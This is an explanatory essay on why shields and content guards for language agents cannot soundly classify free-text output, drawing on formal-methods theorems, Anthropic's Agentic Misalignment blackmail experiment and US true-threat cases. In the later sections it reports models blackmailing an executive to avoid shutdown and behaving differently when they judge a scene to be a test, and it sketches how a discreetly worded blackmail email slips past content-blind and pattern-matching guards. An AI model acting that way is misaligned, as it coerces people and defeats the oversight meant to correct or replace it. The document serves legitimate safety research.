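# Why free-text outputs of language agents resist finite semantic abstraction

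## Shields, finite alphabets and messages written by an agent

A shield is a program that checks each action of an automated agent against a formal safety rule before the action takes effect, and blocks or replaces any action that would lead to a breach. Researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, developed shields for robots and for controllers that learn by trial and error. More recently, several groups have begun building them for language agents, which are language models that act through tools, for example by sending email or publishing posts.

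Building a shield usually starts with a finite list of action types. A robot's commands fit such a list easily. An email is harder to classify because it can do harm through its meaning alone, and nobody has a list of meanings. The difficulty is in sorting messages correctly rather than in the richness of language, since a list with two entries, "harmful" and "harmless", would be enough for a perfect shield if something could put every message under the right entry. This leaves the question of whether anything can do that sorting without judging what the message means.

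### Language agents and tool calls

A language model only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, which are functions in an ordinary program that the model may request. OpenAI's *function calling* guide describes the cycle in five steps. The application sends the model a request together with the list of tools. The model returns a tool call, which contains the name of a tool and a value for each of its arguments. The application runs the matching code, then sends the result back, and the model either writes its final answer or makes further calls. So only the application contacts the mail server, and a shield acts after the application receives a call and before it runs the code.

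A developer can restrict a tool's argument to a few listed values. For example, the weather tool in OpenAI's guide has a units argument that accepts only "celsius" or "fahrenheit", and the guide recommends such lists to make invalid calls impossible to express. In a tool `send_email(to, subject, body)`, a developer could restrict `to` to the entries in an address book in the same way. But `body` is free text, meaning that its declared type is "string" and any string is valid. The agent can therefore write anything there, even under a setting that forces each call to match the declared format.

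### From a safety rule to a shield

The standard shield construction comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017). It starts with a rule about sequences of events, which must be a safety rule, meaning that any sequence that breaks it has a finite beginning after which nothing can repair the breach. "Never email a stranger after opening a patient's record" is a safety rule, but "Answer every patient eventually" is not, because at any given moment the answer may still come.

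A program then translates the rule into a finite automaton, which is a small set of states with a table of moves between them. The email rule needs three states: "no record opened", "record opened" and "rule broken". It also needs three types of event: opening a record, emailing a stranger, and everything else. Each type is a letter, and the list of letters is the alphabet. Opening a record takes the automaton from "no record opened" to "record opened". If the agent then emails a stranger, the automaton moves to "rule broken" and stays there.

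For many rules, looking one step ahead is not enough. Alshiekh and colleagues show this with a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for three seconds. If the controller opens the valve when the tank holds 95 litres, no rule is broken immediately, but up to 6 litres may flow in before the valve can close, while nothing flows out, and no later decision can rule out an overflow.

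To plan ahead, the method adds a second automaton that coarsely describes how the environment can behave, and combines the two automata into a game. In each round the environment supplies an observation and the agent picks an action. The agent loses if the game ever reaches a state in which the rule is broken. The game treats the environment as an opponent because the shield has to work against every behaviour that the second automaton allows. The solver starts with all states in which the rule is intact. It then removes each state where some observation would leave the agent with no action that stays inside the set, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove. The remaining states form the winning region, from which the agent can keep the rule forever.

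The shield is then little more than a lookup table that lists, for each state, exactly the actions that lead to another state in the winning region. For the tank, the game has 602 states, and the shield blocks opening the valve at any level above 93 litres, because 94 plus 6 makes 100.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield prevents any breach of the rule, provided the environment behaves as modelled. They also prove that it forbids an action only when allowing it could lead to a breach that nothing could later prevent. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, call a strategy that leaves the agent this much freedom "maximally permissive".

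A message shield is sound if it lets no harmful message through, and permissive if it blocks no harmless one. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a shield can be sound by blocking everything or permissive by blocking nothing. Classical shields achieve both with respect to their letters, but this is not always possible. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) proves that no shield is both safe and maximally permissive when the rule limits the probability of a bad outcome instead of excluding it.

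### Why the alphabet is finite, and what that costs

Every step of the construction uses finiteness. The automaton's table needs an entry for each letter in each state. The solver has to try each letter in turn to see where it leads. The striking-out ends because a finite set can shrink only finitely many times. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly describe the classical method as limited to discrete states and actions.

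A finite alphabet can describe a world with infinitely many states. A water level can take any value between 0 and 100, but Alshiekh and colleagues give it only three labels (below 1, from 1 to 99, above 99). Combined with two valve settings, these make an alphabet of six letters. A labelling function, also called an abstraction function or an observer function, assigns each concrete case to a letter. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a function to shield a model that may have infinitely many states.

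In the tank example, the labelling function sorts only what the controller observes, because the two actions need no sorting. A language agent's actions do need sorting, because its tool calls can vary without limit. A refund, for example, can have any amount. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a system that evaluates a fixed set of yes-or-no conditions on each call, such as "the tool is *refund*" and "the amount is at most $42", and passes only the answers to the automaton. Each combination of answers is one letter, so *n* conditions give at most 2ⁿ letters, however many different calls the agent can make.

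So infinitely many messages are no obstacle either, as long as a labelling function can sort them. With the alphabet {harmful, harmless}, the automaton has two states and the game is easy to solve. The resulting shield permits messages labelled "harmless" and forbids those labelled "harmful", and it is sound and permissive if the labels are right.

The shield's guarantee depends on that condition, because the synthesis takes the labelling function as given. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a shield-building library in which the user writes this function by hand in Python. The correctness proof of Alshiekh and colleagues likewise covers the sequence of labels and actions, not the actual water level. If a faulty sensor reports a full tank as half full, the tank can overflow even though the proof still holds.

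### A robot command and an email body

The method can work well even when a language model is involved, as *SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) shows. It shields a four-legged robot that takes orders in plain English. A language model translates each order into a bitvector, a fixed-length string of zeros and ones, here 17 bits long. Four bits record which feet touch the ground now, and four record which feet touch it next. Two give the gait and four the speed, from 0 to 15. The last three are for turning, crouching and jumping. Another 20 bits describe the surroundings: terrain, slope, obstacles, wind, battery level and disturbances.

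That makes 131,072 possible commands and about a million possible situations, or about 137 billion pairs. The number of pairs is finite, and the designers can write rules about named fields instead of listing every pair. For instance, the speed must not exceed 3 on slippery terrain, and the robot must not gallop on a slope above 8.

Rodríguez and Sánchez tested the shield in simulation on four robot variants, with 120 scenarios each and 1,000 steps per scenario. Without the shield, the robots broke the rules 495 times when a person gave the orders, 560 times when a language model did the planning, and 356 times when the planning model also received explanations of corrections. With the shield, there were no violations in any of these settings. Even when an order was odd, such as to dance like a kangaroo, the translating model produced a valid 17-bit command, and the shield corrected it where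 necessary.

The translation can be wrong, and the robot may trot when its owner wanted it to walk. But a wrong translation cannot get past the rules, because the 17 bits are both the letter that the rules check and the only thing the robot carries out. The rules are about speed and gait, which the bits specify.

An email body could also be encoded as bits. If a mail server accepts at most 1,000 characters, drawn from the 95 printable characters of a basic English keyboard, then only finitely many bodies are possible, although their number has 1,978 digits. But an email has no fields like those of the robot command, in which four particular bits give the speed whatever the other bits contain. The fifth word of an email can be a dose, a name or part of a joke, and its effect depends on the rest of the text and on who reads it. The letters of any alphabet small enough to write rules about can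 therefore only summarise messages, while the recipient reads the full text.

Developers of shields for language agents acknowledge this limit. ContrAgent enforces only what the structure of tool calls exposes, and Xiao and colleagues write that "free-form semantic harms need a separate content-level check". In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) present a shield that steers agents through written company procedures, such as the steps for booking a business trip. They use a language model to sort incoming text into a small set of labels, so that a tool's reply about a distance becomes, say, "500 km or more". They offer no such check for the text that the agent itself writes. They state that MENTOR cannot ensure that this text is correct, and that the shield therefore does not suit tasks that require interaction with people.

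### Twelve letters for three emails

A message's metadata is the information available without reading it, such as its sender, recipient, channel, length, time and number of readers. A labelling function that uses only metadata is content-blind. A semantic judgment is a decision by a person or a model that depends on what a text means in its context.

In a hypothetical pharmacy, an agent writes to patients and staff. Its shield distinguishes three classes of recipient (colleague, registered patient, stranger), two channels (email, text message) and two audience sizes (one reader, several readers), which gives an alphabet of 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 letters. The agent proposes three emails.

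| Body | Letter | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| Take 1 tablet every 8 hours. | patient, email, one reader | no |
| Take 8 tablets every 1 hour. | patient, email, one reader | yes |
| The staff meeting moves to Tuesday. | colleague, email, several readers | no |

The alphabet is fine enough to enforce the rule about strangers and patient records, and it separates the staff notice from the other two emails. But the correct dose and the overdose share a letter, so in any given state the shield must permit both or forbid both. If it permits them, the overdose goes out and the shield is not sound. If it forbids them, the patient never receives the correct instruction and the shield is not permissive.

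A rule about order, such as requiring the agent to look up the prescription before writing, does not help because either email could follow the lookup. Adding metadata to the alphabet, such as length and time of day, does not help either. Both bodies contain the same 28 characters in a different order, so the two emails would still share a letter. A short proof shows that every content-blind labelling of free text has this problem. The way around it is to let the agent choose only among approved messages.

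Searching the text mechanically for forbidden words or patterns is a middle course between ignoring it and understanding it. A pattern that catches "8 tablets every 1 hour" will miss "one tablet now, then another every seven or eight minutes". *AgentTrust* (2026) compares fixed rules with language models on a collection of mainly semantic attacks, meaning that the danger depended on intent and not on a recognisable string. The rules classified 48.1% of the cases correctly, while four language models acting as judges scored between 83.6% and 85.2%.

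Fixed checks do much better where the harm shows in the sequence of tool calls. Xiao and colleagues ran ContrAgent on R-Judge, a test set of 571 records of agent behaviour, 301 of them unsafe. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are justified with the share of unsafe records caught, was 91.8%, against 74.4% for GPT-4o, now an old model, and about 89% for human judges. So a shield that makes no semantic judgments can outperform judges that do, on material that suits it. The unsafe records that ContrAgent missed were the ones whose danger was semantic.

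### Where the judgment can come from

Human reviewers and learned classifiers, which are models trained or prompted to sort texts, can supply the semantic judgment that a content-blind labelling function lacks. Both make errors, and each error causes the shield to let a harmful message through or block a harmless one.

The best judge in *AgentTrust* was wrong about roughly one case in seven, and the human judges on R-Judge also made mistakes. Newer models may well do better, but a lower error rate is a different kind of assurance from the one that solving the game gives for the tank.

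Developers already accept that trade. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an auto mode in which a classifier checks each tool call, so the user does not have to approve every step. Anthropic has made this mode the default on most of its subscription plans, according to its announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may occasionally block benign actions and may still allow some risky ones, for example when the user's intent is ambiguous or when the model knows too little about the environment to see the risk.

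## What can be proved about labels and output policies

If an agent can write any text, a shield that uses only metadata can be sound only by blocking everything. Such a shield would otherwise be attractive because it needs no classifier, and every classifier makes mistakes.

### Messages with the same metadata

Suppose an office agent sends 1,000 emails to colleagues, and two of them are threats. Each email goes to one reader during working hours, so a content-blind labelling function gives them all the same letter. The shield can allow that letter and let both threats through, or block it and stop the 998 harmless emails as well. If it tosses a coin for each email instead, one threat and 499 harmless emails get through on average, so threats still make up 0.2% of what the colleagues receive.

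In general, a message is a pair (*m*, *t*) of metadata *m* and text *t*. A content-blind shield decides from *m* and its current state, which depends only on the letters of earlier events. In any given state, it therefore makes the same decision on (*m*, *t*) for every text *t*. Suppose that under every *m* the agent could write at least one harmful text. A sound shield must block that message, so it must block every message with metadata *m*. Since this holds for every *m*, the shield blocks every message.

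Adding the minute of sending to the metadata would not make the shield sound. The two threats might then have labels that none of the other 998 emails share, so a rule made in hindsight could separate them perfectly. But the shield also has to handle future emails, and the agent can write a threat at any minute of the day. If past threats came mostly at night, blocking night-time emails would probably prevent some future threats, which may be worth doing, but the shield would still be unsound. The assumption concerns what the agent could write under given metadata, not what it usually writes. There are exceptions, such as an email with an empty subject and body, which can hardly threaten anyone. A sound shield could allow such emails, though they would be of little use to the office.

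Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, prove a more general version. Their guard receives an observation of the world, and several possible worlds may produce the same observation. The most permissive sound guard accepts an action only if it would be acceptable in every world that fits the observation. This guard makes no mistakes exactly when no two worlds with the same observation require opposite decisions. For the office agent, the possible worlds are the messages it might have written, and the observation is the metadata.

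Alglave and Cousot's running example is a woman called Oma who renews her passport with an agent's help. A check finds her form ready, and Oma then changes a field, but nothing records the change. A guard that receives only the result of the check cannot accept the unedited form and reject the edited one. Alglave and Cousot remark that "more computation over the unchanged trace cannot reveal the unrecorded edit". A content-blind shield also lacks information, so running it with a stronger model or on a faster computer would not improve it.

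They also prove that adding possible worlds can only reduce what the best sound guard accepts. So the more an agent can write, the less a sound content-blind shield can let through. Many companies route their agents' calls through a gateway, a single program that can inspect and refuse each call. The theorem applies there too, so a check at the gateway works only if the gateway receives the information the check depends on.

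The underlying idea predates language agents. *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) classified security rules by the information a monitor must keep to enforce them. One of the paper's monitors records which events have happened but not their order. This is enough to enforce the "Chinese Wall" rule, which bars a consultant who has opened one company's files from opening a competitor's, but not a rule that permits only the sequences *a-b-c-d* and *b-a-d-c*. The monitor's record is the same after *a-b* as after *b-a*, so it has to allow both *c* and *d* in each case, and *a-b-d-c* gets through. Fong proves that a monitor that distinguishes more histories can enforce more rules. A content-blind shield can distinguish as many sequences of letters as its designer likes, but it never distinguishes two texts.

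### Four ways out

The conclusion rests on four assumptions: the agent can write any text, the harm depends on the text, no harmful message may get through, and the labelling function does not depend on the text. A designer who wants a useful shield has to give up at least one of them.

- Restrict which texts the agent can send. If the pharmacy's agent can only pick from a list of approved messages, some letters no longer contain a harmful message, and a sound shield can allow them.
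- Restrict attention to harms that metadata settle. Emailing a stranger after opening a patient's record breaks the pharmacy's rule whatever the email says, so a content-blind shield can enforce that rule without error.
- Accept some harm and limit its amount. If 2 emails in 1,000 are threats, a cap of 50 emails a day lets through about one threat every ten days. The guaranteed limit is much weaker, since an agent that has turned hostile could make all 50 emails threats.
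- Read the text, which means giving up on a content-blind shield.

The first three keep the shield simple, but they limit either what the agent can do or what the shield can guarantee. Reading the text seems to avoid both drawbacks, if a program that receives every character of a message can sort messages without error.

### Guards that read the text

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, work out when that is possible. Their model consists of a generator, a policy and a guard. The generator, which represents the language model, is a program that turns a prompt and a random seed into a finite string of characters. It is "full" if every finite string is a possible output for some prompt and seed. The policy is a set *B* of forbidden strings. The guard is a program that receives the prompt and the output and always stops with either "block" or "pass".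 They call a guard exact if it is both sound and permissive.

A set of strings is decidable if some algorithm stops on every string and correctly answers whether it belongs to the set. In their main theorem, Amer and colleagues prove that, for a full generator, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

If there is a decision algorithm for *B*, the guard can run it on each output and block the members of *B*. Conversely, we can use an exact guard to decide whether a string *w* is in *B*. We run the generator on all pairs of prompt and seed, in a fixed order, until it outputs *w*. The search ends because the generator is full. We then give the guard *w* and the prompt that produced it. The guard blocks *w* if and only if *w* is in *B*, so the search and the guard together decide *B*.

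If the policy is undecidable, every guard errs on infinitely many strings. If a guard erred on only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of corrections, and the corrected guard would decide the policy. If the guard is sound, all its errors are harmless outputs that it blocks, and if it is permissive, all of them are forbidden outputs that it passes.

This limit applies however the guard works, even if it is itself a language model. Any randomized guard gives the wrong answer on some output with probability at least ½. Amer and colleagues also prove that when a policy forbids infinitely many strings, no algorithm can tell from the code of an arbitrary guard whether that guard is sound. This is true even of a ban on a single word, which is a decidable policy. It may still be possible to prove that a particular guard is sound.

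### Which policies are decidable

The simplest decidable policy is a list of banned phrases. Suppose the policy forbids every text that contains "kill you". An automaton with nine states can enforce it by reading the text one character at a time, tracking how many of the phrase's eight characters it has just matched, from 0 to 8, and blocking the text if the count reaches 8. The alphabet consists of the keyboard's characters, so labelling requires no judgement.

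Amer and colleagues note that this works for any regular language of banned phrasings, meaning any set of strings that a finite automaton can recognise. Such a policy can take some account of context, for example by forbidding a word unless a particular second word directly follows it. The automaton takes one step per character of text.

But this guard exactly enforces a policy against outputs that contain the phrase, whereas the office wanted a policy against threats. The guard correctly follows its own policy when it blocks "That commute will kill you" and passes "It would be a shame if something happened to your shop".

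Policies about what a text states can be undecidable. Consider an agent that sends statements about whole numbers, built from addition, multiplication and the usual logical words, and a policy that forbids every false statement and no true one. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can list exactly the true statements. An algorithm that decided the policy could be used to produce such a list, so no guard can enforce the policy exactly. If the statements can use addition but not multiplication, however, their truth is decidable. Whether a policy about meaning is decidable therefore depends on the subject matter.

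Agents sometimes send programs, such as a script attached to an email, and Rice's theorem (1953) applies to these. Under the theorem, any class of programs defined purely by what its members compute is decidable only if it contains every program or none, as Franco and Gershenson (2026) state it in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. Amer and colleagues adapt the theorem to the actions a program performs while it runs, because a program can do damage without ever returning a result.

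To see why the theorem holds, suppose a script *q* deletes the reader's files. For any program *e*, one can write a new script that first runs *e* in isolation, so that *e* cannot affect the files, and then does what *q* does if *e* stops. The new script deletes the files exactly if *e* stops. An algorithm that could recognise file-deleting scripts could therefore be used to decide whether any given program ever stops. This is the halting problem, and Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm solves it.

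A tester who runs a script in isolation will eventually see any deletion it performs, but if none has happened yet, no waiting time is long enough in general to prove the script safe. If every script had a time limit computable from its text, the tester could run it to the end, and the policy would be decidable again.

Franco and Gershenson apply the same reasoning to agents that write and run programs. They describe an agent that asks a computer to run some program *p* and, once *p* has finished, to run a dangerous program. Predicting whether this agent will ever do anything dangerous amounts to predicting whether *p* stops. They conclude that no guardrail for such agents can avoid both false alarms and misses. No finite blacklist is sound either, since every program has infinitely many variants that do the same thing.

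Most harmful emails, though, contain no program and work through what a person does after reading them. Amer and colleagues therefore also model the recipient, as a function from messages to sequences of actions. They call a recipient "instructable" if a mechanical procedure can turn any program into a message that makes the recipient carry out that program exactly. For such a recipient, the set of messages that lead to a harmful action is undecidable, because a guard that could recognise them could also be used to recognise harmful programs.

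An instructable recipient has unlimited time and memory and never makes an error, so it is more like an idealized computer than a person. The result is, in the paper's words, "not a theorem about persuasion". It also doesn't automatically apply to an AI agent that sometimes follows instructions hidden in the documents it reads, because following some instructions is a much weaker ability than faithfully executing every possible program.

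### Stopping an action and stopping a delivery

A guard judges a program before it runs. Amer and colleagues compare a guard with a monitor, which watches a program while it runs and can stop it before each action. The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues are monitors, except that they usually replace an unsafe action instead of ending the run.

Suppose the harmful actions form a fixed list, such as "delete a file" and "transfer money". A monitor stops the program when its next action is on the list and otherwise lets it run. This monitor is exact, even though no guard can tell from the program's text whether the program would ever perform such an action, because the monitor only has to recognise the next action when it comes. The designer must be able to list the harmful actions, and the monitor must observe every action and be able to stop each one in time.

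Suppose the harm lies in delivering a text. In the formal model, the program writes characters one by one and then performs a special action, denoted "!", which hands the finished string to a reader or to a machine that runs it. Before the "!", the monitor has to decide whether the string *w* written so far is forbidden. A guard would have to answer the same question, and watching the program write the characters doesn't make it easier to answer. By Proposition 1, no monitor is exact if the policy on delivered strings is undecidable.

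This explains why the same shield can be excellent at one task and useless at another. When a coding agent runs a script inside a sandbox, deleting a file is itself an action that passes through the monitor. When the pharmacy's agent emails a patient a dose that is too high, only `send_email` passes through the monitor. The harmful action is the patient swallowing the tablets, which the monitor can't observe. Amer and colleagues add that a monitor can stop the harmful action if it does observe what the recipient does later. So if the email goes to a second agent whose tool calls also pass through a shield, that shield may catch what the first one missed, but there is no such shield when the recipient is a person.

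### How far undecidability reaches

Rice's theorem is about programs, so it does not prove that filtering ordinary text by meaning is impossible in general, although some authors draw that conclusion. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) uses the theorem to argue that content filters cannot, in general, decide whether a text breaks a rule about its meaning. But the same paper limits the theorem to systems that govern programs in a general-purpose language by the programs' semantic properties. The theorem therefore applies to a script attached to an email but not to a threat written in the email's text.

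Even for programs, the theorem applies only when length is unlimited, and every deployed agent has a length limit. A language model stops after some maximum number of characters, and a mail server rejects messages that are too long. Amer and colleagues point out that a policy on texts up to a fixed length forbids only finitely many strings, and every finite set is decidable because, in principle, the guard could look each text up in a table. An exact guard therefore exists for every policy on emails of at most 1,000 characters, including policies that are undecidable when length is unlimited.

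Such a guard exists, but it may be impossible to build. There are far too many possible emails to store the table. A much shorter program might give the same answers, but somebody would have to find it. If the unlimited policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can produce the correct guard for every maximum length. For agents that run programs, prediction may also take too long. Franco and Gershenson prove that once context and running time have fixed limits, predicting whether the agent will do something dangerous becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete. This means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. Amer and colleagues do not show how much computation the exact guard requires for an arbitrary policy on short texts.

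The theorem about infinitely many errors also doesn't imply that a guard errs often in practice. Suppose the texts that an agent writes follow some fixed probability distribution. Then some finite set of texts covers, say, 99% of what the agent writes. A guard that passes the harmless texts in this set and blocks everything else is sound, and it blocks a harmless message at most 1% of the time. So the infinitely many errors can all fall on texts that rarely occur. Such a guard exists for every policy, decidable or not. But building it requires knowing which texts in the finite set are harmless, and for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can determine that for every such set.

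A guard's low average error rate is less reassuring when an adversary is searching for its errors. Amer and colleagues show that if an adversary accounts for a share *α* of all uses, gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability *σ*, and causes a loss of at least *λ* when it succeeds, the expected loss per use is at least *ασλ*, whatever the guard's average error. With an adversary in 1% of uses, a 10% success rate and a loss of $50,000, that is at least $50 per use. Because the bound also holds for decidable policies, it is a reason to worry about adversaries rather than undecidability.

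Two other groups have looked for limits that hold for texts of bounded length. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) distinguish semantic censorship, which judges what a text means, from syntactic censorship, which checks its form. They use Rice's theorem to show that semantic censorship of program descriptions is undecidable, but concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real, bounded systems. They also give an impossibility result for bounded texts that depends on what the recipient can decode. This result is compatible with the lookup table, which presupposes a fixed set of forbidden strings, because in their setting the same string can be harmless to one reader and harmful to another.

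Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are language models and standards of harm for which no efficient filter can tell harmful outputs from harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. They concede that the models they construct behave in a contrived way, and note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise in the output.

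That remark fits ordinary threats rather well. A person who knows the sender and the recipient can often recognise a threat within seconds, without solving a halting problem. None of these theorems implies that a classifier must misjudge a two-line email, and none explains the errors of the judges in *AgentTrust*, so the difficulty with threats and defamation must have another explanation.

The theorems assume that the policy is already a definite set of strings, and Amer and colleagues treat how to specify that set as a separate question. Specifying it is easy for phrase lists. For threats and defamation, nobody has written down such a set, and a fixed set of strings could not define them anyway, because the same words can be harmful in one situation and harmless in another.

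The pharmacy's correct instruction, "Take 1 tablet every 8 hours", would be dangerous if it went to a patient whose prescription says one tablet a day. A guard that reads only the email's full text has to treat the two emails alike. The argument from shared metadata therefore applies to text as well, and so does the theorem of Alglave and Cousot. Reading the text lets a guard distinguish some emails that have the same metadata, but it still cannot distinguish two cases that differ only in facts it does not receive. For the tablets, the missing fact is in the pharmacy's own database, and a designer can pass it to the guard. For a threat, it may be the history between two people, much of which is not in any database.

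## Threats: a blackmail email and the law of true threats

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment in which language models handled the email of a fictional company. Many of them blackmailed an executive when given the opportunity. Their threatening emails are a useful test case for shields because a person who knows the situation recognises the blackmail at once, but nearly everything a shield could record about such an email is ordinary.

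### An office agent and an executive's affair

The model under test plays Alex, an agent that reads and sends email at a company called Summit Bridge. Its instructions give it a goal, for example to serve American interests. It receives a batch of emails. Some reveal that the company is adopting a different goal and that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is about to replace Alex with another system. Others reveal that Kyle is having an affair. Nobody tells Alex to use that information, and the model can write to anyone or do nothing.

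Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers (Fortune, 2025), running the blackmail scenario 100 times on each. Leading models blackmailed Kyle in 65% to 96% of their runs, according to VentureBeat. Inspect Evals' *Agentic Misalignment*, a public version of the test, lists some of the original rates beside those from a repeat with ten runs per model. The rate fell from 96% to 90% for Claude Opus 4, from 80% to 60% for GPT-4.1, from 65% to 30% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 15% to 0% for GPT-4o. Ten runs are too few to estimate a rate precisely, but the models rank in the same order. When Anthropic removed the conflict over goals and left only the planned replacement, Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed Kyle in 86% of runs.

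In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, the blogger thezvi recounts a dispute about the experiment's realism. A critic who writes as nostalgebraist objected that the scenario was too contrived to match any situation in which a company would really use a model. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed that it was unrealistic. He replied that the aim was to find out whether any situation leads models to do serious harm without being told to, and that Anthropic does not want its models to blackmail people even in a scene that looks like fiction. His reply justifies the experiment for that aim, but the 96% is therefore not an estimate of how often office agents blackmail people.

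The critic also rewrote the scenario to resemble an ordinary switch from one AI supplier to another. Claude Opus 4 then blackmailed the executive in only 1 of 30 runs, though it often told other employees about the affair. The critic said the count might have missed one or two subtle attempts, so even the person who wrote this version was unsure of having recognised every blackmail email.

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test. Part of this improvement may be specific to the test. In the longer technical version, also titled *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations very different from its training, the model still misbehaved much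 more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not receive that training.

Recent models also tend to recognise the test. According to figures relayed by thezvi, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 55% of the runs in which it judged the scene to be real and in 6.5% of those in which it judged it to be a test. In its report on Haiku 4.5, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic declined to give full results because the model so often remarked that it was in a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. In some runs where Claude neither blackmailed anyone nor voiced suspicion, the method still produced sentences such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". These translations can be wrong, but they make blackmail rates of zero harder to interpret.

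Not all models from other developers have improved. When independent researchers repeated the test in 2026, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still blackmailed Kyle in more than 90% of runs. A low blackmail rate does not make a shield unnecessary, because the shield's soundness depends on what an agent could write.

### The email as a shield receives it

In one of the emails that Anthropic published, which begins "I must inform you", a company's email agent warns a colleague, Kyle, that his wife and the board will receive documentation of his affair if he shuts the agent down at 5 p.m. as planned. It promises confidentiality if he cancels. The email is a few sentences long and goes from the company's own agent to one colleague, so a content-blind shield has to treat it like a reminder about a budget meeting.

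A filter that searches the text would find little more. The email contains no insults, violent verbs or mentions of weapons. It mentions a disclosure, a deadline and confidentiality, all of which also appear in a lawyer's letter about a settlement. An agent can also be more discreet. Suppose Alex writes: "Kyle, while sorting the inbox I came across your messages to Jessica. I'm sure you would prefer to keep them private. Could we talk before this afternoon's shutdown?" The same email could be a courtesy from a human assistant with nothing at stake. Coming from Alex, it is threatening because Alex gains if the shutdown does not happen, and Kyle knows that. Google's small model Gemma 3 12B did something similar in the 2026 runs when it posed as another employee and alluded to the affair, mentioning Kyle's wife by name but stating no threat.

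A rule about the order of events would also require a semantic judgment. For example, if the shield forbade Alex to write to Kyle after Alex had read that Kyle plans to replace it, something would have to read the incoming emails and decide which of them announce a replacement. A cruder rule, requiring a person to approve every email to an executive, would move the judgment from the program to that person.

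The blackmail rates depend on semantic judgments. In the Inspect Evals version, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4 by default, reads each response and decides whether it is blackmail. The developers wrote the grader's instructions specifically for the blackmail scenario, which gives it an advantage over a shield in a real office, where nobody would have described the threat in advance.

### Four cases about threats of violence

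Courts also have to decide whether words are a threat, and their opinions record the facts they relied on. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects most speech, but Calvert (2023) explains in *Counterman v. Colorado* that the Supreme Court lets governments regulate several kinds of expression, and that these exceptions typically evolve over decades. One exception is for "true threats", which are serious statements that the speaker means to commit unlawful violence. Kyle had to fear exposure rather than violence, and blackmail falls under separate extortion laws. But in both cases somebody has to work out what the words convey to the recipient.

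In *Watts v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed a jury's conviction of Robert Watts for threatening President Lyndon Johnson, which an appeals court had upheld. At a protest in Washington, Watts, who was 18, had told a discussion group that he had to report for an army medical examination and was not going. He said that if the army ever made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was "L.B.J." The justices pointed out that Watts was speaking in a political debate, that his statement depended on a condition he had vowed would never come about, and that his listeners had laughed. The condition is in the text, and a shield could receive the setting as an extra input. But listeners can laugh only after hearing the words, so a program that decides before delivery would have to predict their reaction.

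The outcome of *Planned Parenthood v. American Coalition of Life Activists* (2002) depended on earlier events. In 1995 the Coalition, an anti-abortion group, published "wanted"-style posters with the names and addresses of doctors who performed abortions. It accused the doctors of crimes against humanity but did not mention hurting them. Gunmen had killed three doctors in 1993 and 1994 after similar posters named them, and some of the doctors on the new posters began to wear bulletproof vests. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held six to five that the posters were true threats, because doctors had by then learned to read such a poster as a death threat.

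The same poster would probably have counted as ordinary protest in 1992, so a labelling function that takes only the poster as input is wrong in one of the two years. Even with the murders in the record, the judges disagreed, and five of the eleven thought the Constitution protected the posters.

*Elonis v. United States* (2015) shows how much can depend on who repeats a text. After his wife left him, Anthony Elonis posted violent lyrics on Facebook, some of them about her, along with notes that they were fictitious. One post closely followed a comedy sketch about how it is illegal to say you want to kill the president. Elonis had watched the sketch with his wife, and he replaced the president with her. She testified that the posts made her fear for her life. After a court granted her a protection order, Elonis asked in another verse whether the order was thick enough to stop a bullet.

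A jury convicted Elonis after the trial judge told it to ask whether a reasonable speaker would foresee that others would take his posts as threats. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the federal statute required a more culpable state of mind than negligence. It did not decide whether the posts were threats. In 2016 an appeals court upheld the conviction again, finding that a correctly instructed jury would have reached the same verdict on the evidence.

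In the fourth case, *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the threat built up over many messages. Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met and who never replied. TeachPrivacy recounts that he opened a new account whenever she blocked him. In some messages he said he was watching her, and in one he told her to die. Others were banal, such as a question about whether she had been in a white Jeep. A filter would pass that question, which would be harmless between friends but is frightening from a stranger who has ignored every attempt to make him stop.

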